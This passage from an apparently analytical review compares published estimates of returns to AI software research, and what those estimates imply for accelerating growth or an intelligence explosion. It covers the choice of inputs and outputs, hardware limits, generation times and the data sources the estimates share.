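| Training efficiency | The gain comes from smaller models trained on less data | 0.5 | 2 |
| Training efficiency | Developers train better models, and ability can stand in for numbers | 2 | 0.5 |
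| Sample efficiency | None that gives a fixed conversion | Unknown | Unknown |

The 1.4 for computer vision is above the required ratio in two of the three rows for training efficiency and below it in the third. For sample efficiency, c could be negative, since a program can learn from less experience by doing more computation.

Using these factors also means assuming that an efficiency gain is fully available on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme counterexample, in which capability equals T × min(A, T) and T is the compute used for training. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, they add nothing until training runs grow, so c falls to zero. Past data would not reveal this limit if companies had always increased T fast enough to keep it above A.

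Even a correct value of c applies only to the abilities that research requires. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where it can check the results easily, without improving as fast at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. An r above one for the software loop would then be weak evidence of how fast AI was improving in medicine or management.

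Burtsev defines capability by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a given standard has fallen, at constant prices. This is close to the measure needed to study the loop, because if the tasks represent AI research, a fall in cost means more research from the same resources. But nobody has estimated the reproduction number from such data, and Burtsev chose its components to illustrate different scenarios.

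Some measures of capability can reach infinity without any dramatic change in what AI can do. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures, which is infinite for a system that never fails, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon, the basis of Tadepalli's capability estimate, could also become infinite. The system would then be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

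### The research that counts as input

The choice of input can change r as much as the choice of output can. In the language model rates given earlier, for example, training efficiency grew by about 1.1 log points a year, or roughly threefold. Each row below divides this rate by the growth of a different research input.

| Research input | Growth in log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 5.2 |
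| Published papers on language models | About 0.6 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.96 |

The estimates all use the same record of progress, but r is more than five times as large with the slowest-growing input as with the fastest-growing one. Much of the difference comes from whether the input covers a broad or a narrow field. Even for chess, Erdil and colleagues could have argued for counting everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs.

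The better choice depends on the purpose. A company's own staff and compute seem the natural inputs for predicting what would happen if that company automated its research. But companies also use one another's ideas, and Burtsev shows that this can change whether progress accelerates. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone and each gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the combined figure is 1.1. Progress then accelerates in the pair, although it would slow in either company by itself.

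Inputs measured in money need a further correction. Doubling a research budget doesn't double research if salaries rise or the additional researchers are less productive. Cunningham and colleagues would subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in spending. They note that no existing price index is suitable, because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't.

AI labour is also becoming a research input. Cunningham and colleagues left its recent growth at OpenAI out of their calibration, partly because their efficiency figure dates from 2024. If AI labour made up 5% of research spending and grew as fast as OpenAI reported, their estimated return to research would fall from 1.0 to about 0.7, unless efficiency was also improving faster.

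Estimates also differ in whether they use the current level of research or its cumulative total. Davidson and Houlden define r by the cumulative total but estimate it from growth in the number of researchers. The total and the number of researchers grow at the same rate if the workforce has been growing steadily for a long time, but not otherwise. If a field employs 100 people for ten years and then 200 for one year, its staff has doubled but its cumulative total has risen by only 20%. If software also improved by 20% in that last year, r would be about 0.26 using staff and 1.0 using the total.

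When λ is below one, the gain from doubling cumulative research depends on how that research is spread over time. If λ is again 0.6 and β is 0.5, and software is already far beyond its starting level, a laboratory that doubles its total researcher-years by keeping the same staff for twice as long gets two doublings of software. If it instead employs twice as many people over the original period, it gets only 1.2 doublings, because some of the extra work is duplicated. The usual description of r, as doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research, is therefore exact only if λ equals one or research grows at a constant percentage rate.

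### Growth that accelerates without becoming infinite

If researchers agreed on every definition and found that r was above one, the Jones law would imply that software becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this conclusion depends on the law's mathematical form and on treating improvement as continuous.

If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. This integral is finite if f(A) is A^1.1 but infinite if f(A) is A log A, although A log A also gives faster-than-exponential growth. Ord thinks the A log A form is plausible if each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for example because they learn a little from one another. But few formulas fall between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push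 the process out of this range.

The generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes, matters more. Suppose that the exponent is 1.1 and the first doubling takes six months. The continuous equation then reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. Now suppose instead that improvements arrive in half-yearly steps, each following the same rule.

| Time | Continuous improvement | Half-yearly steps | Steady doubling every six months |
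|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 560-fold | 300-fold | 128-fold |
| 7.5 years | Infinite | 10-million-fold | 33,000-fold |

With half-yearly steps, software improves far more than it would by steady doubling, but the improvement is always finite. Ord proves that it can become infinite only if infinitely many trips round the loop fit into a finite period and their gains add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff described a process in 1985 that meets both conditions. If AI researchers double computing speed in two years, and faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years.

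Ord doubts that real generation times can shrink towards zero. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades, while improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that connects it to its tools, but such changes would probably soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the work, settle into a fast exponential and eventually slow as software approached its limit.

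A delay also limits growth in Burtsev's model, although it does not change the threshold. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between an improvement and its effect on research, the effect of a small extra gain in capability takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research takes place in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 2, the minimum is six months.

In the version of Davidson and Houlden's model that shortens training runs, training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and each halving uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it doubles after every six instead. This rule predates Ord's paper by a year and sets no minimum training time, whereas Ord is concerned that there may be one.

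Ord acknowledges that people who use these models need a hyperbola to fit only part of the process. In the table above, the continuous curve and the half-yearly steps differ by less than a factor of two after three and a half years, which suggests that a hyperbola can do this. An r above one can therefore still be informative about the early stages.

Researchers cannot tell from a measured elasticity whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on f(A) at every level of software and they can measure returns only over the range that software has already covered. Ord regards a measured elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion and a value below one as limited evidence against it. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" when the growth rate rises as software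 improves. By their definitions, an r above one could produce self-sustaining acceleration without an intelligence explosion.

A value below one does not rule out major change. In one of Burtsev's illustrative simulations, the reproduction number never reaches one, yet feedback from AI research brings superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 74. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, though it would leave the shape of the growth curve unchanged.

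## The estimates side by side, and how they have moved since 2021

Tadepalli compared the efficiency estimate of 1.07 with five earlier figures and wrote that the central values all lie between 0.8 and 4. But 4 is the top of a range in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the highest central value in the comparison is 1.89.

The table below adds the estimates that Tadepalli left out, including Ho and Whitfill's 0.96. "Fixed hardware" marks figures that already account for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. The last column shows whether each estimate's interval is above one, below one or spans it. If an estimate has no interval, the column uses its central value.

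| Source | Field | Output | Research input | Central r | Interval | Relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 2020 | US economy | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | None | Below |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI software | Assumed efficiency growth | Research spending | 1.25 | None | Above |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | US economy | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | 0.14–0.36 (95%) | Below |
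| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess | Playing strength, converted to computing power | Test runs | 0.825 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Across |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer vision | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Across |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Across |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | SAT solvers | Running time | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | Above |
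| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Linear programming | Running time | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | Across |
| Greenblatt, early 2025, corrected | Language models | Algorithmic efficiency | Staff and compute | 1.5 (0.9 with fixed hardware) | None | Above (below with fixed hardware) |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software | Efficiency and capability | Mainly authors | None (fixed hardware) | 0.5–2 (judgement) | Across |
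| GATE, 2025 | AI software | Software efficiency | Research labour | 1.25 | 0.4–4 (from the range for β) | Across |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI software | Efficiency and capability | Authors | 1.2 (fixed hardware) | 0.4–3.6 (outer limits, judgement) | Across |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Above |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Across |
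| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | Training efficiency | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None | Below |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI research | Research taste | Taste and experiments | 0.79 (implied, fixed hardware) | Roughly 0.1–4.5 (90%, implied) | Across |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026 | AI software | Training efficiency | Researchers | About 1.2 (implied) | None | Above |
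| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Three areas of AI | Average of earlier estimates | Mainly papers | 1.39 | None | Above |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Language models | Training efficiency | Staff and chips | 1.0 | None | At one |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly language models | Running cost and training efficiency | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Across |

Twelve of the software estimates have an interval. Ten of those intervals include 1, and the other two, for language models and SAT, lie above it. Most of the intervals do not allow for fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill's allowance, which divides r by three, would lower the language-model interval to 0.36–1.07 and the SAT interval to about 0.43–2.3, so both would include 1.

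The intervals also have different probability levels. At a common level of 90%, the chess interval is 0.58–1.07, Tadepalli's is about 0.52–2.2, and Davidson and Houlden's is about 0.45–3.2. The chess interval is the narrowest partly because it covers only statistical error, while Davidson and Houlden tried to account for all their uncertainty.

### The AI estimates on one scale

The central values near one are not directly comparable. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 includes gains in capability and a reduction for fixed hardware, but Tadepalli's 1.07 includes neither. The next table compares them by giving labour a weight of one third in research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, and holding compute for experiments fixed. It first counts a doubling of efficiency as one doubling of AI labour and then, in the last column, as two, which is Davidson and Houlden's allowance for more capable models.

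| Estimate | Author's final figure | Common scale, efficiency only | Common scale, with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language-model papers | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision papers | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, return to research | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's inputs | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
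| Tadepalli, efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.27 | Not applied |

The common-scale figure for Davidson and Houlden starts from the 1.4 for computer vision and omits their other adjustments. Tadepalli's figure falls the most because it counted only staff as research input, so the conversion has to add compute first. The last column omits Tadepalli's figure because Tadepalli treats capability as a separate condition.

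The papers' final estimates range from 0.32 to 1.2, a factor of 3.8. On the common scale, the estimates that count only efficiency differ by a factor of 2.3, and all are below 1. When capability is also counted, one estimate is above 1 and another is just below 1.

The weight of one third comes from OpenAI's budget and could easily be too low. With a weight of 0.5, the efficiency-only figures would range from about 0.43 to 0.95, still below one. But any fixed weight assumes that labour can keep replacing compute at the same rate, and Whitfill and Wu got contradictory results on whether it can.

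### Why two similar calculations give 1.2 and 0.32

On the common scale, the estimates still differ mainly because they measure research input differently. The number of language-model papers grew about half as fast as OpenAI's combined staff and compute, which accounts for a factor of two. Tadepalli's slower rate of efficiency growth accounts for nearly all the remaining difference.

The authors' final figures also depend on choices that the common scale removes. The next table breaks down the largest gap, which is between Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 and the 0.32 that Ho and Whitfill's method gives for OpenAI. Growth rates are in log points per year.

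| Choice | Davidson and Houlden | Ho and Whitfill | Effect on the ratio of the two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 1.1 | × 0.84 |
| Growth of research input | 0.64 (authors) | 1.15 (staff and compute) | × 1.8 |
| Credit for capability | 2 | 1 | × 2 |
| Credit for post-training | 1.45 | 1 | × 1.45 |
| Reduction for fixed hardware | 0.42 | 0.33 | × 1.27 |
| Worsening returns by 2030 | 0.7 | 1 | × 0.7 |
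| All choices together | | | × 3.9 |

The product is slightly above the actual ratio of 3.8 because Davidson and Houlden rounded their starting value down.

The credit for capability matters most to this gap, followed by the choice of input. The compute adjustment explains little of it because both results include a large one. The adjustment matters far more when comparing either result with an unadjusted figure, such as the 1.44 for computer vision.

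Efficiency growth also explains little of the gap, since both calculations use rates close to one log point a year. But if the 0.32 estimate used Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, with the same growth in research input, it would rise to 0.67, closing more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

### Common sources behind the agreement

Eight of the central values for AI lie between 0.96 and 1.26. This agreement would be stronger evidence that r is near one if the estimates were independent, but most share data and two are almost the same calculation. Ho and Whitfill divided an efficiency growth rate of 1.1 by input growth of 1.15. Cunningham and colleagues divided a threefold annual gain by threefold growth in inputs, which in logs is 1.1 divided by 1.1.

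Several estimates use the finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in computer vision halves every nine months. Erdil and colleagues used it for their estimate of 1.44, and Ho and Whitfill used it for theirs of 1.26. The 1.44, rounded to 1.4, became the main evidence in both Forethought papers. Tadepalli gave the nine-month rate a weight of one sixth. GATE, like Chan and colleagues, draws on estimates that use this rate.

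Davidson and Houlden's final figure of 1.2 depends less on the nine-month rate than their starting value suggests. Their correction for the scale of hardware multiplies r by 9/16, which replaces the nine-month rate with Hernandez and Brown's 16-month rate. If the nine-month rate were instead 12 months, the starting value would fall by a quarter, but the correction would become 12/16 and cancel the change. The final figure therefore depends on the 16-month rate and the count of vision authors.

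The study of 231 language models has similarly influenced later work. Cunningham and colleagues based the threefold annual gain in their calculation on its halving time of 8.4 months, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also used the study. Tadepalli gave its rate a weight of one sixth and used its uncertainty for another study that had published none. Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.1 comes from research of the same kind.

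An error in the 8.4 months would therefore change several estimates. The figure's 95% interval extends to 14.3 months. At that value, if Ho and Whitfill used the same rate, their language-model figures would fall from 1.89 to about 1.1 and from 0.96 to 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues' return to research would fall from 1.0 to about 0.5, but Tadepalli's figure would fall only from 1.07 to 0.99.

The staff data overlap as well. Tadepalli's 0.86 is the average of the growth rate that Ho and Whitfill reported for OpenAI, 0.85, and a rate of 0.88 from Epoch AI's headcounts. The upper end of Tadepalli's range for research input, 1.15, is Ho and Whitfill's combined figure for staff and compute, and Tadepalli set the lower end to mirror it, so Tadepalli's interval partly restates the earlier calculation. Tadepalli also points out that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues inferred their growth rate for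 software researchers, 110% a year, from their model's calibration rather than measuring it.

If eight estimates are equally precise and shared sources account for half the variance of their errors, together they provide roughly as much information as 1.8 independent estimates. The true share is unknown, but using common methods probably increases it. Nearly all the AI estimates assume that efficiency and research were growing in balance, which was badly wrong for chess.

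### What caused each revision

Most of the revisions came about because researchers changed what they measured or adjusted for. The last column below is the top of each published range divided by the bottom, so a falling ratio would mean researchers had become more certain.

| Revision | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main cause | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 to 2023 | About 0.3 | 1.25 | Software instead of the whole economy | No ranges |
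| Davidson, 2023 to March 2025 | 1.25 | 0.5–2 | New data, credit for capability, reduction for fixed hardware | None, then 4 |
| Davidson, March to August 2025 | 0.5–2 | 1.2 | Separate adjustments to much the same data | 4, then 9 |
| Davidson, August 2025 to 2026 | 1.2 | About 1.2 | Language-model data, no reduction for fixed hardware | 9, then none |
| Epoch AI, computer vision, 2024 to 2025 | 1.44 | 1.26 | Papers instead of authors | 2.9 both times |
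| Epoch AI, language models, within 2025 | 1.89 | 0.63 | New reduction for fixed hardware | 3.0 both times |
| AI Futures Project, April to December 2025 | 1.56 and 2.77 | 0.79 | New model based on research taste | None, then roughly 45 |
| Lifland, December 2025 to August 2026 | 0.79 | 0.91 | New evidence on research taste | Not published |

None of the ranges clearly narrowed. Forethought's widened when Davidson and Houlden wrote out the adjustments one by one, although both ranges came from judgement and the March paper attached no probability to its range. Chess still has the narrowest interval of any software, and none of the later papers in the comparison refitted a model to the Stockfish record.

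Davidson's central figure has hardly moved since 2023, but this stability is largely a coincidence. In 2023 Davidson assumed that efficiency was growing by about 0.28 log points a year and research input by about 0.22. The computer vision data behind the 2025 papers gave 0.92 and 0.64, both roughly triple the earlier rates, so the ratio changed little. The 2025 papers then added large upward and downward adjustments that nearly cancelled. The figure of about 1.2 in the 2026 paper measures something different again, because that model lets hardware improve and does not reduce r for a shortage of experiments.

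In 2024, Epoch AI estimated returns just below one for chess software and higher for other software. It warned that software progress might depend on better hardware but did not estimate the size of the effect. In a 2025 essay for the same institute, Ho and Whitfill put the effect at a factor of three. This adjustment lowered the central estimate, which new data on language models had raised well above one, to well below one.

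A later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives reasons to revise the estimates both up and down. Some earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them would raise r. But the same analyses left out innovations that work best at large scale, and including these would lower r because they would be harder to find on fixed hardware.

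The AI Futures Project made the largest downward revision. Davidson and Houlden had already considered its April 2025 forecast aggressive, and their own model gave only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the forecast's median scenario. In December 2025 the forecasters replaced their method with a model in which better research taste drives the feedback loop, and the implied ratio fell below one. Lifland raised two of the model's settings in August 2026 because of new evidence on research taste, and his settings now imply a ratio of 0.91. The other two forecasters' published settings imply 1.13 and 1.19, but neither had published earlier settings for comparison.

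The project's November update shortened its forecasts far more than the August one had, but it left the parameter distributions unchanged and gave no new value for returns.
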